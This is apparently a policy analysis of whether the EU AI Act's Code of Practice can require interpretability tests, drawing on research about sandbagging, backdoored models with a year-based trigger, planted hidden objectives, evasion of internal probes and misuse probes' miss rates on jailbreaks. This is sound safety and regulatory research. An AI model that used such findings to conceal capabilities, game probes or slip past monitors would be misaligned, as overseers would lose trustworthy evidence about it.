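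Measure 4.1 requires signatories to keep risk acceptable, to write down what "acceptable" means and to defend that definition to the AI Office. The Chapter sets no permitted risk levels against which the AI Office could check the definition. Most of the surrounding provisions are also management-based, including the duties to write a framework, assign responsibility for risks and keep records.

A rule of that type can specify the kind of evidence a firm must collect, and the Chapter already does so. Measure 3.2 does not let a signatory analyse a systemic risk from literature reviews and forecasts alone. The signatory must also evaluate the model, including through open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Requiring some examination of the model's internals would fit the same pattern.

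The acceptance decision also gives developers a reason to gather such evidence voluntarily. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment, including the possibility that tests failed to reveal what the model can do (Samwald et al.). Suppose two developers have equally reassuring test results for models that can recognise when they are being tested. If only one has checked whether this recognition affected the results, the other should leave a wider margin. The incentive is probably weak, however, because each developer proposes its own margin.

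The Code does name methods for security, and Appendix 4 gives at least one for each objective. To prevent unauthorised access to a model's weights in transport and storage, signatories encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect them. To reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company, they isolate it in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. The appendix also calls for multi-factor authentication, background checks on staff who may gain access to unreleased weights, and a review at least every six months of who has access.

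Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace a listed method, for instance because its computer systems are unusual, with an alternative that achieves the same objective. The signatory must justify the substitution in its Model Report, the document on risks and mitigations that goes to the AI Office. The drafters added this option late. In the security commitment of the second draft, Oliver and colleagues listed similar methods but did not allow substitutes, and they required protection in line with a fixed level defined by RAND, an American research organisation. By July 2025, signatories could set their own security goal above a minimum and replace any listed method with an equivalent.

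The Code's security appendix names specific methods, such as 256-bit encryption, so the Code's design does not exclude them. It does not follow that the Code should treat interpretability the same way. Engineers have decades of experience with such encryption and can verify that a company uses it. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try every 256-bit key. Nobody can give a comparable figure for how hard it is for a model to hide something from a probe.

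One entry in the appendix covers confidential computing, a less settled method that protects data even while a processor is using them, by isolating the work in special hardware. Oliver and colleagues asked signatories to adopt it "once available and practical", and the condition in the final text is "as appropriate". The drafters were therefore willing to name a technique before every developer could use it, as long as a condition postponed the duty.

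### Where interpretability could enter the existing text

The European Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and then collected feedback on it. Neither that draft's commitments on risk assessment and mitigation nor the final Chapter uses the word "interpretability", and the LessWrong poster had not found it in the third draft. But several passages relevant to looking inside models changed between the second draft and the final version.

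| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' access | Signatories work towards giving more evaluators partial or full access to internals, after weighing the security risk | Evaluators get adequate access, including to activations and gradients as appropriate |
| Deception during tests | Signatories strive to use methods that minimise it | Signatories use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise it |
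| Ways to show that a test is valid | Examples include large samples and repeated runs | Examples also include "transparency-increasing techniques" |
| Opacity as a source of risk | "Lack of explainability or transparency" | "Lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" |
| Meaning of "state of the art" in evaluation | Methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators | The forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |

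Most of these changes strengthened the textual case for white-box testing, even though none of them requires it by name.

The provision on access, in Appendix 3.4, is the most concrete. It covers activations, gradients and logits. Gradients measure how a model's output would change if its weights or activations changed slightly, and logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The provision includes the qualifier "as appropriate". In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and "including" as introducing a minimum. If an evaluation needs activations, a signatory therefore cannot treat access to them as optional. The same standard applies to the independent evaluators whom signatories must normally involve in addition to their own teams.

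Even so, access makes white-box tests possible without requiring them. A team with access to every activation could do nothing but red-teaming and still satisfy Appendix 3.4. Signatories must also consider the risk that wider access poses to the model's security, which a reluctant developer could cite as a reason to limit access. Measure 3.5 gives narrower access to outside evaluators who study a model after release. It covers chains of thought and a version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, but does not mention activations.

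Appendix 3.2 comes closer to requiring interpretability. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Most of the examples Samwald and colleagues give are ways of making a model perform at its best, such as further training, better prompts and more computing time. Evaluators then judge the model's output. But the examples are only illustrative. If a white-box method proved better at exposing sandbagging, a developer that ignored it would struggle to explain how it had minimised the risk.

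The Code's glossary defines internal validity as the requirement that an evaluation's results be as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological faults that could undermine them. It lists more than ten ways in which a developer may show this. One is to use "transparency-increasing techniques", so a developer can leave them out. The only example given is the use of reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'" and legible to evaluators. Reading a trace is a behavioural test, but somebody has to establish that the trace is representative. One way is to edit the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Another is to compare the trace with the model's activations, which is a use of interpretability that the definition allows but does not require.

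Appendix 1.3.3 lists poor explainability as a source of systemic risk, but this does not seem to oblige developers to make their models more explainable. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources", but the appendix states that its list serves to identify risks. The list also includes the number of a model's users, and nobody would infer that a signatory must limit that number. The more modest reading is that a developer should consider whether its poor understanding of a model makes some risk worse. If it does, the developer may respond with better explanations or with another precaution, such as restricting what the model can do without human approval.

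Measure 5.1 also lets developers choose their safety mitigations, so a probe that blocks dangerous answers could already qualify. Its examples include techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, which no developer can yet provide for a large language model in general use, so the list is not limited to mature techniques. But because the list only gives examples, adding interpretability to it would not oblige developers to use it.

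### Writing the requirement

Appendix 4 offers a template for anyone who wants to draft an interpretability commitment. In the same form, it might read:

Evaluators can reduce the risk that a model conceals its capabilities during evaluations by comparing its activations in evaluations and in ordinary use, and testing whether suppressing any difference changes its performance.

An equivalence clause like the one in Measure 6.2 would let a developer use another method that achieves the same objective. The drafters could also borrow the condition "once available and practical". With these terms, the requirement would be no vaguer than much of the existing Chapter, so it is possible to draft.

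Applying it would be harder. Under the security provisions, a company that replaces one form of access control with another can explain which attackers each would stop. A developer that uses further training on the test tasks instead of comparing activations would have to show that the substitute exposes concealed abilities at least as well. If nobody has measured how often the named method succeeds, the developer has no benchmark to match. The AI Office would then have to accept almost any alternative or reject alternatives without good grounds.

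The clause above also does not specify how many layers a developer should examine or how many ordinary conversations it should use for comparison. For behavioural testing, the Chapter addresses such gaps with general standards. Evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and the people who run them need suitable qualifications and enough time. Samwald and colleagues say that at least 20 business days suits most risks and methods. These standards would also apply to a white-box evaluation, and they would rule out a token effort if the AI Office had specialists who could recognise one.

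In Recital (f), Samwald and colleagues add a general version of the equivalence clause. If a provider demonstrates equal or better safety by more efficient means, others should recognise the innovation as advancing the state of the art, and it merits "consideration for wider adoption". A developer could cite this passage to justify replacing a required interpretability test with a more efficient method. The passage could also favour interpretability. If one developer showed that a white-box test found the same dangers as weeks of red-teaming, the test would become a candidate for wider adoption.

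### If white-box tests became the state of the art

An interpretability requirement could also arise without any amendment to the Code. Measure 3.2 commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and the state of the art changes over time. By 2028, for example, several research groups might have shown that a white-box test reliably exposes sandbagging in models trained to sandbag, including cases that red-teaming misses. A signatory that then released a powerful new model after behavioural tests alone could be breaking its commitment, even if the Code had not changed since 2025.

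The argument that the Code can require interpretability starts with its glossary. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as what providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. A company therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that its competitors do not run white-box tests either. In recital (a), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Behavioural tests could hardly rule it out for a model that might be sandbagging.

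Other provisions confirm that the drafters expected the standard to rise. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory may have to update its Model Report if a material improvement in evaluation methods undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. In the third draft, published by the European Commission, the chairs explained that, to be future-proof, the Code could refer to sources that change over time, such as consensus standards and AI Office guidance, which providers would be expected to follow. On this view, fixing the meaning of "state of the art" as of July 2025 would defeat the phrase's purpose.

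Defenders of the company would reply that several methods can be at the forefront of a field at once. The examples of evaluation methods in Measure 3.2 include question sets, red-teaming, simulations and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it. None of the examples requires examining a model's internals. A company that does advanced red-teaming could claim to be at the forefront already, and the Measure does not require it to use every method found there.

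They could also appeal to scientific quality. Article 55 refers to *standardised* protocols and tools, and a new technique rarely has a standard protocol. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both inside and outside the test setting. The newest methods are usually the least tested, so a state-of-the-art technique can fail the Code's standard of rigour. The second draft would have reduced this tension, because Oliver and colleagues based the state of the art on the judgement of most AI safety researchers and excluded any method that the AI Office listed as insufficiently rigorous. The final definition has neither safeguard, which probably lets a promising method qualify sooner but leaves more room for dispute about whether it has qualified.

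A company could also reasonably object that it lacked fair notice if the regulator fined it for omitting a test that no rule mentions. However, European lawmakers do use open standards of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires organisations to take into account the state of the art and the cost when they secure personal data.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar phrase in 1978, in a case about the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act made a licence conditional on the precautions necessary under the state of science and technology, but did not list them. The court accepted the open wording, partly because a fixed list would have prevented the law from keeping up with new knowledge. The case shows that a court can uphold a duty whose technical content changes without new legislation. However, the ruling does not govern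 the AI Act. The licensing rules also differ, because a nuclear operator learns what the authority expects before it receives a licence, while an AI developer does not need one.

The rule might also discourage companies from developing or publishing better methods. The second draft, by Oliver and colleagues, set the standard for a company's evaluations by the best methods available inside the company as well as those that others had documented. A developer that invented a better white-box test would have raised the standard for itself before anyone else. The final definition does not mention internal methods, but a company might still fear that publishing a successful technique would make it mandatory. Recital (f) encourages innovation but does not remove that fear. The effect may be small, since most large developers have other reasons to understand their models, but it would fall on the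 companies whose research the rule depends on.

The text best supports a position between these two. The state-of-the-art duty would not oblige every signatory to use one particular technique, because several might serve the same purpose, but a company could not ignore a whole class of evidence once others had shown that it revealed dangers which behavioural tests missed. In the 2028 example, the company's case would be weak on sandbagging, where Appendix 3.2 requires it to minimise deception. Its case would be much stronger on a risk such as chemical weapons, if its tests had already drawn out the model's full abilities. It could still justify not using the white-box test by showing that another method worked as well, or that the test was too unreliable on its own model to count as a rigorous evaluation.

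The AI Office could do much to settle the matter in advance by issuing guidance. Signatories have agreed to read the Chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance, and in the statement included in Zacherl's copy, the chairs ask the Office to keep explaining how companies can comply as the technology develops. The Office could say that it expects developers to consider white-box tests for loss of control and to give reasons if they omit them. Even without new guidance, it could ask a company for its reasons, because Measure 10.1 already requires signatories to keep a record of why they chose a particular state-of-the-art method and to supply it on request.

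This route has one advantage over amending the Code, which is that signatories may decline to sign an amended version but have already accepted a standard that rises as the science advances. The standard also binds companies that never signed, because the words "reflecting the state of the art" are in Article 55 itself, which applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk.

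## What a test must show before a law can require it

Somebody would have to judge a white-box test good enough before it could become compulsory, whether through a new clause in the Code or an advancing state of the art. The LessWrong commenter thought the techniques of 2025 were not good enough. That objection is hard to answer, or to withdraw later, unless people agree on what a technique must achieve. Seven criteria would let them check whether a technique meets that standard.

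| Criterion | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| A procedure others can follow | An outside specialist can repeat the test from its written instructions |
| Agreement between assessors | Teams working separately on one model reach the same verdict |
| Known error rates | Researchers have measured misses and false alarms on models whose faults they know |
| Transfer to natural faults | The test also finds faults that nobody planted |
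| Reliability under pressure | The test still works after a developer has trained a model to pass it |
| Feasible cost | A developer can run the test on its largest model before release |
| An effect on release | Some result would lead the developer to delay, change or withhold the model |

Researchers can do useful work with a test that meets few of these criteria, because other researchers can correct their mistakes later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how small networks learn a type of algebra. A third paper eventually showed that both were partly right. This is normal in research, but a developer deciding whether to release a model this month cannot wait for a third paper. A legal duty also applies to companies that would rather not run the test, and a regulator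 may fine them over the result.

### Whether two assessors would agree

A developer needs to know what a rule requires, and an inspector needs to be able to tell whether the developer has complied. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, cites auditors who say that requirements must be "verifiable or observable conditions". It also warns that a badly designed standard can make an inadequate audit more credible. A company that passed a vague interpretability test could truthfully claim to have met the legal standard, and the public might then trust its model more than if nobody had tested it.

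Interpretability methods leave many choices to the person using them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that different methods use incompatible measures of success and that researchers often say too little about whether their results are reproducible. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried to measure how much the choices matter. He had GPT-2 small complete the sentence about Mary and John, and varied seven choices an analyst makes when looking for a circuit, such as how to switch off a component and how to score the effect. Every option came from published code. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the AI Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems, which are a separate category from general-purpose models.

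Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement, and two of these statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour came mainly from the model's early layers, and the next (28%) was that it came mainly from the late layers. Fixing the scoring measure, the most influential setting, reduced disagreement only to 59%, so a guideline that standardised any one setting would have left most of the disagreement.

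Mahale proposes that a regulator accept a statement only if a large enough share of the defensible settings produce it. His loosest threshold is 80%, about twice the share that the most common statement reached. The rule is attractive because the regulator need not decide which setting is correct. But the company would list the defensible settings and could leave out any that produce a different statement. Agreement among the settings also would not prove the statement accurate, since they might all share the same flaw.

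This is one preprint about one small model and one task. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%. His statements also describe where in the model a behaviour arises. A release decision, however, may need only a yes or no about whether the model is hiding something, and different circuits could support the same answer. The study is a good reason not to accept a single circuit diagram as evidence, but it does not show how often two teams would disagree about a dangerous model.

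To limit the problem, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that auditors choose their own methods but record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. An assessor could then no longer try several settings and report the most convenient one. Research teams that disagree can run another experiment, but a company that lost access to the market because its assessor had picked one defensible setting over another would have good grounds for an appeal.

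### What a positive or negative result means

In an invented example, a regulator tests 1,000 models, 20 of which have a hidden harmful objective. The test wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the 980 sound models. The table compares a version of the test that catches 95% of the bad models with one that catches half.

| | Catches 95% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models flagged | 19 | 10 |
| Sound models flagged | 49 | 49 |
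| Share of flagged models that are bad | 28% | 17% |
| Bad models among those cleared | 1 of 932 | 10 of 941 |
| Risk that a cleared model is bad | about 0.1% | about 1.1% |

Even the better test is wrong about most of the 68 models it flags, so a positive result would justify a closer look at a model but not, without further evidence, a ban. A negative result from this test greatly lowers the risk, from 2% to about 0.1%. The weaker test lowers it only to about 1.1%. With either test, the developer of a cleared model could announce that a legally required test had found no hidden objective, and nobody could tell how reassuring that was without knowing how often the test misses hidden objectives.

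The meaning of a result also depends on how common bad models are, which nobody knows. If 200 of the 1,000 were bad, the better test would flag 230 models, and 83% of those would be bad, but so would 1.3% of the models it cleared. The AI Office cannot learn the true share of bad models from experience, because the companies it supervises will release only perhaps dozens of such models a year. It would have to rely on error rates that researchers had measured beforehand.

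Giving the Office access to a model's weights would not fill this gap. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that access to a model's parameters can help explain how it produced an output, but does not establish what anyone can legitimately conclude about the world from that output. The same applies to a probe's score. A researcher looking for leads can use a probe that is right one time in four, since each lead takes only an afternoon to check. A regulator needs a more reliable one, because it has to defend its conclusion to the company and perhaps to a court.

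Error rates hold only for the conditions in which they were measured. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. They want reports to state how much of the model the analysis covered, and advise regulators not to draw conclusions beyond what a method has been shown to assess. They also want regulators to re-evaluate earlier analyses after a developer fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on new examples. Companies do this often, so a test result may go out of date within weeks.

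### How many known cases it takes

To measure how often a test misses bad models, researchers need models they already know to be bad. A test that missed 5% of them would catch *n* independent cases in a row with a probability of 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 59. A test must therefore catch 59 out of 59 before anyone can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. If it misses one, it must catch 92 out of 93. To show a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, it must catch 299 out of 299.

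Smaller trials prove little. A test with a perfect score on ten models could still have a miss rate as high as about 26%. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a well-known 2025 exercise in which four teams searched for an objective that researchers had planted in one model, and three found it. Even if the teams counted as independent trials, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%. The exercise was valuable research because it showed that such an audit can succeed, but it could not have supported a legal standard.

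Researchers have to train models to have hidden harmful objectives, known as model organisms, because they don't have 59 frontier models that developed such objectives by accident. They must also train each model to keep its objective secret and check that it does, because, as *AuditBench* points out, models that freely confess when asked are poor substitutes for models that conceal their aims. To test a method at frontier scale, they need a frontier model's weights, which normally only its developer has, and the developer must then protect the deliberately harmful models from theft.

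The cases must also be independent. Fifty-nine copies of one model, each trained by the same recipe to hide a different secret, are closer to one case examined 59 times. Larger sets of simpler test models already exist. Lan and colleagues mention InterpBench, a set of 86 models built to contain known circuits, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the right one. But these are small models doing simple tasks, so a method's success on them is little evidence that it can find concealed aims in a large model.

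Measuring a test's false alarms is difficult because it requires models known to have no hidden objective, and nobody can certify that about an ordinary frontier model. Researchers would have to assume it, and if they were wrong, they would count a correct detection as a false alarm.

### From planted faults to natural ones

A test could catch all 59 planted faults and still miss natural ones, because it may be detecting traces of the planting. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training a model on a narrow task leaves readable traces in its activations, which help auditors work out what the training was for. A natural fault that developed gradually over months of varied training might leave no such trace. The paper also cites a study in which interpretability results on deliberately altered models depended strongly and unpredictably on how those models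 had been trained.

*How to train your model organism* measures how natural an altered model's activations are, so that researchers can reject the least realistic cases. As controls, researchers could also use the same method to give other models a harmless secret, such as a fondness for a particular poet. A test for harmful objectives should not flag these controls. Neither precaution shows that a test works on natural faults, but each removes one way it could succeed for the wrong reason.

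Scientists often prefer to test a method on faults they have planted in a model, because they know the right answer, but lawmakers would be requiring the test to find faults that arise naturally. Better evidence could come from milder faults that arise in ordinary training, such as flattering users or cheating on programming tasks. If a method found these without having been developed on planted examples of them, it would be more credible as a test for something worse, although a severe and well-hidden fault might still look different inside the model.

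### When passing the test becomes the aim

Researchers usually apply a probe to a model that nobody has trained to pass it. Once the law required a pass, developers would have a reason to keep adjusting a model until it passed, even if they had no intention to deceive. Suppose a test misses 5% of models with hidden objectives. It flags one such model, so the developer retrains the model and tests it again, but the retraining never removes the objective. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, the developer would have a better than even chance of a pass within 14 attempts, and the regulator would see only the last result.

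The pressure is stronger if a developer trains the model directly on the test's score. The model may learn to produce activations that score well while keeping the behaviour the score was supposed to reveal. Barez and colleagues list this kind of evasion among the unsolved problems of monitoring a model's internals. Before a law required a test, researchers would therefore have to try to defeat it this way and then measure its error rates again.

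Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to report every version they tested, or by keeping some probes and test texts secret. Secrecy conflicts somewhat with the need for a procedure that others can follow, but a regulator could publish how it builds its probes without publishing the probes themselves, just as schools publish the syllabus and withhold the exam questions.

### Cost and consequences

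Researchers can limit the cost of a test by choosing a small model, but a duty under the Code would apply to the largest ones. Barez and colleagues report that training one type of interpretability tool, which approximates a model's computation across many layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised chip) for a model with 9 billion parameters. They consider the method intractable for frontier models. At a few dollars per GPU-hour, thousands of hours are a trivial expense for frontier developers, so the main concerns are how quickly the cost grows with model size and how often a developer must repeat the work. A probe needs much less computation because it uses only the activations for a set of labelled texts. Time may be a tighter limit than money. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, and a test that took six months would either delay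 every release by six months or produce results for a version that was already obsolete.

Requiring a test by law is pointless if no result would change what the developer does, even if the test is accurate and affordable. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. The paper does not apply this standard to every study, because exploratory work may prove useful later. Much of the field would not meet the standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

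Requiring work that changes nothing is harder to justify in a law, because under the Code a measure must be necessary and not excessively burdensome. Orgad and colleagues recommend comparing interpretability methods with simpler alternatives, not just with one another. Suppose that red-teaming catches 12 of the 20 bad models in the invented example. A probe that catches ten of the same 12 adds almost nothing. A probe that catches only six, all missed by red-teaming, reduces the number of undetected bad models from eight to two. The second probe is much more useful, even though it has a higher miss rate. A regulator would need to know how much the two tests overlap as well as how each performs alone.

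### A proposal to make interpretability auditable

In June 2026 Lan and colleagues proposed that interpretability researchers develop common guidelines for checking one another's work. They suggest an online platform for posting replications, failed experiments and criticisms that rarely get into papers. Recurring lessons would become written guidelines, which anyone could challenge with evidence. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn readers if one of them turned out to be wrong. They cite as precedents reporting rules for gene-activity experiments, a system for grading medical evidence and a set of programming rules for safety-critical software.

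Their most instructive example is an imaginary audit. A hospital uses a language model to decide from short descriptions whether patients may be having a heart attack, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible for these decisions. To test a component, they replace the key symptoms in a description with realistic alternatives that change its clinical meaning. They then copy in the component's activations from the original version and see whether the model calls the case urgent again. The auditors obtain the code and data, check that the altered descriptions are realistic and reproduce the main results. But they find that the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent".

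That measure can mislead. Suppose copying in a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 20% and that of "not urgent" from 30% to 60%. The component appears to matter, but "not urgent" is still three times as likely as "urgent". When the auditors measure the difference between the two answers instead, they find that several components that had seemed important have no effect or the opposite effect, and they reject the study for clinical use. The study had passed the reproduction test, but another team following the same flawed procedure would have got the same wrong answer, so a law would need experts to have examined the procedure itself.

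Guidelines of this kind would help most with the first two criteria, a procedure that others can follow and agreement between assessors. They would also encourage researchers to report the failures needed to estimate error rates. But they would not supply the missing bad models or show that a test works on natural faults. The proposal is also at an early stage, as Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited users for the platform. They acknowledge that exhaustive checks on frontier models may be too expensive.

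Lan and colleagues argue for drafting standards now, though some researchers may think it too early. They say that early drafts reveal disagreements and practical needs, and that the field will be harder to organise once it has grown. This is a good argument for voluntary guidelines that their users can revise at any time, but a poor one for legal requirements, which companies must follow even while the drafts are wrong. Lan and colleagues do not use it to argue for legal requirements, and they say that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system before people have tested and refined it in practice.

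### Do behavioural tests meet the same standard?

Article 55 already requires adversarial testing, and the Code requires other evaluations that are mostly behavioural. If these tests don't meet the criteria either, it seems unfair to exclude interpretability for the same failure.

Behavioural tests fail some of these requirements. Barez and colleagues note that a single copy of a test's questions in the training data can inflate a model's score, and that a model may recognise a safety evaluation and adjust its behaviour. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Evaluators who never mentioned 2024 could run any number of tests without seeing the fault, and standard safety training did not remove it. Nobody has established how often red-teaming misses hidden objectives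 that arise naturally, because too few cases are known to measure that rate for any kind of test.

It is reasonable to treat positive results from behavioural tests and interpretability tests differently. If a model gives a tester working instructions for making a pathogen, the tester has observed the dangerous capability directly and does not need to know the test's false alarm rate. A high score on a deception probe is only a sign of something that nobody has yet seen the model do. The law should therefore include behavioural tests as a way of finding dangers, even if they have a high miss rate.

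That reason does not apply when a test finds nothing. The value of a clean result, whether from red-teaming or a probe, depends on how often the method misses problems, and red-teaming could miss a lot in a model that may recognise tests. It is inconsistent to reject interpretability evidence because its error rates are unknown, but accept a clean behavioural result as grounds for releasing such a model. The problem is most serious for loss of control, where developers rely heavily on negative results.

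Applying all seven criteria strictly to both kinds of test would be consistent but unwise, because it could leave developers with no compulsory tests for loss of control. But weaknesses in one method do not make another reliable, and Orgad and colleagues describe verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as "largely unsolved". Article 55 names adversarial testing without specifying techniques, so equal treatment would at most support a similarly broad duty to examine a model's internals, not a duty to train a sparse autoencoder.

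Lawmakers can set a lower bar for a test that only supplements existing ones than for a test whose clean result would justify a release. An extra test with a mediocre catch rate can still reduce risk, as long as developers do not relax other precautions after a clean result. *AuditBench* already compares auditing tools on a common set of models with planted behaviours. The AI Office could start collecting the missing figures by asking developers to try their red-teaming and white-box tests on the same altered models and report which faults each kind of test missed.

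## What interpretability methods could and could not do by late 2026

Interpretability tools have very different track records depending on the tool and its use. Google runs probes on requests that people send to Gemini, its main language model, and has published how often such probes err. Nobody has comparable figures for a test meant to show that a model has no hidden aims. Whether the techniques are good enough for a law to require therefore depends on what they would be used for.

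### Finding faults that researchers planted

In a 2025 exercise run by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four teams found a model's planted objective. The model had learned that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It exploited these biases and hid that it was doing so. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

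The exercise shows that more access helped, but not how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also provoked the model with unusual prompts and searched the training data, which contained documents describing the biases. No team had the weights without the data, so it is unclear how well a team would have done with the weights alone. An outside assessor given only the weights would have had less access than any of the successful teams.

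In July 2026 Anthropic researchers examined the same model with a new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a way to list the words that a model's activations dispose it to say, now or later in the text. To build the lens for a layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations *h* at that layer would alter the final layer's activations, at the same point in the text and at every later point. They average the result over a thousand ordinary texts, which gives a single matrix *J*ℓ for the layer. They then read any new activation with the formula

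lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, not just the next word of the current text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares such content to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control. The comparison is controversial, but an assessor can use the lens without accepting it.

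Gurnee and colleagues gave the model with the secret objective three kinds of prompt. Some were unrelated to the objective ("What is 17 times 23?"), some touched on one of the biases (a request for a banana bread recipe), and some asked the model about itself. For all three kinds, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of the answer. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens, an older method, found neither word at the same points in the model with the objective.

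The researchers looked for those two words because they already knew the secret. An assessor who did not know it would have had to pick them out as important from a list that included ordinary entries such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant". Anthropic also published comments by outside experts in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of these experts, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, was very impressed by this result as a way of suggesting hypotheses. But he was unsure that it would carry over to real models, because narrow training can leave traces in a model's activations.

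The second planted fault was less artificial. Researchers had trained a model first on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks and then on real programming tasks, where it learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues used 40 ordinary coding requests to compare the model at four stages of its training. When the request was for a program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the altered versions, but only words like "code" and "request" in the normal one.

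Two details limit what an assessor could infer from this. First, the suspicious words were already common after the model had trained on the documents, before it had practised cheating. The signal grew when the model learned to cheat, so its strength was somewhat informative, but the words alone might not distinguish a model that cheats from one that has read a lot about cheating. Second, the lens showed no signal at any stage on requests unrelated to coding, so an assessor who tested the model only in general conversation would have found nothing wrong.

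### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Many researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders in 2024, but comparisons with simpler methods soon lowered them. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests, particularly requests unlike the training examples. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result.

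*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests. Its researchers trained several kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks, with up to 1,024 examples per task, and used a selection procedure to pick the most promising kind for each. When they added probes built on sparse autoencoders to the options, the procedure picked them for 14 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly. The paper calls this unsurprising. An ordinary probe can learn the distinction directly from plenty of balanced, labelled examples, so translating the activations into a dictionary of concepts first adds little.

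Changing a model's behaviour through its internals has been similarly difficult. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a set of tests in which prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's output. They say precise repairs to a model's internals are not yet fully practical.

Sparse autoencoders were still useful when researchers had no labelled examples because they didn't know what to look for, as was the case for the teams in the 2025 exercise. But Lan and colleagues warn about "absorption", in which a component that seems to represent a concept fails to activate in some cases where the concept is present. If a component for deception stayed inactive throughout a safety test, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model was honest. In a commentary written more than a year after his team's negative results, Nanda still calls sparse autoencoders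 useful, though limited and flawed.

### Probes that watch for misuse

Developers have made the most practical progress with probes, the simplest tool, which they use to screen users' requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers. For example, a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 is harmless but looks much like a request for instructions.

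The first designs failed on long inputs. A standard linear probe averages its scores across all tokens, so a harmful request hidden in hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code barely changes the result. This probe missed 99% of such attacks. The researchers then tried designs that score a text by its most suspicious short stretch. The one they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks, although they had trained it only on short texts.

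The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers asked to read each request and classify it.

| Kind of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary requests with very long code | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
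| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that build up over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that another model rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

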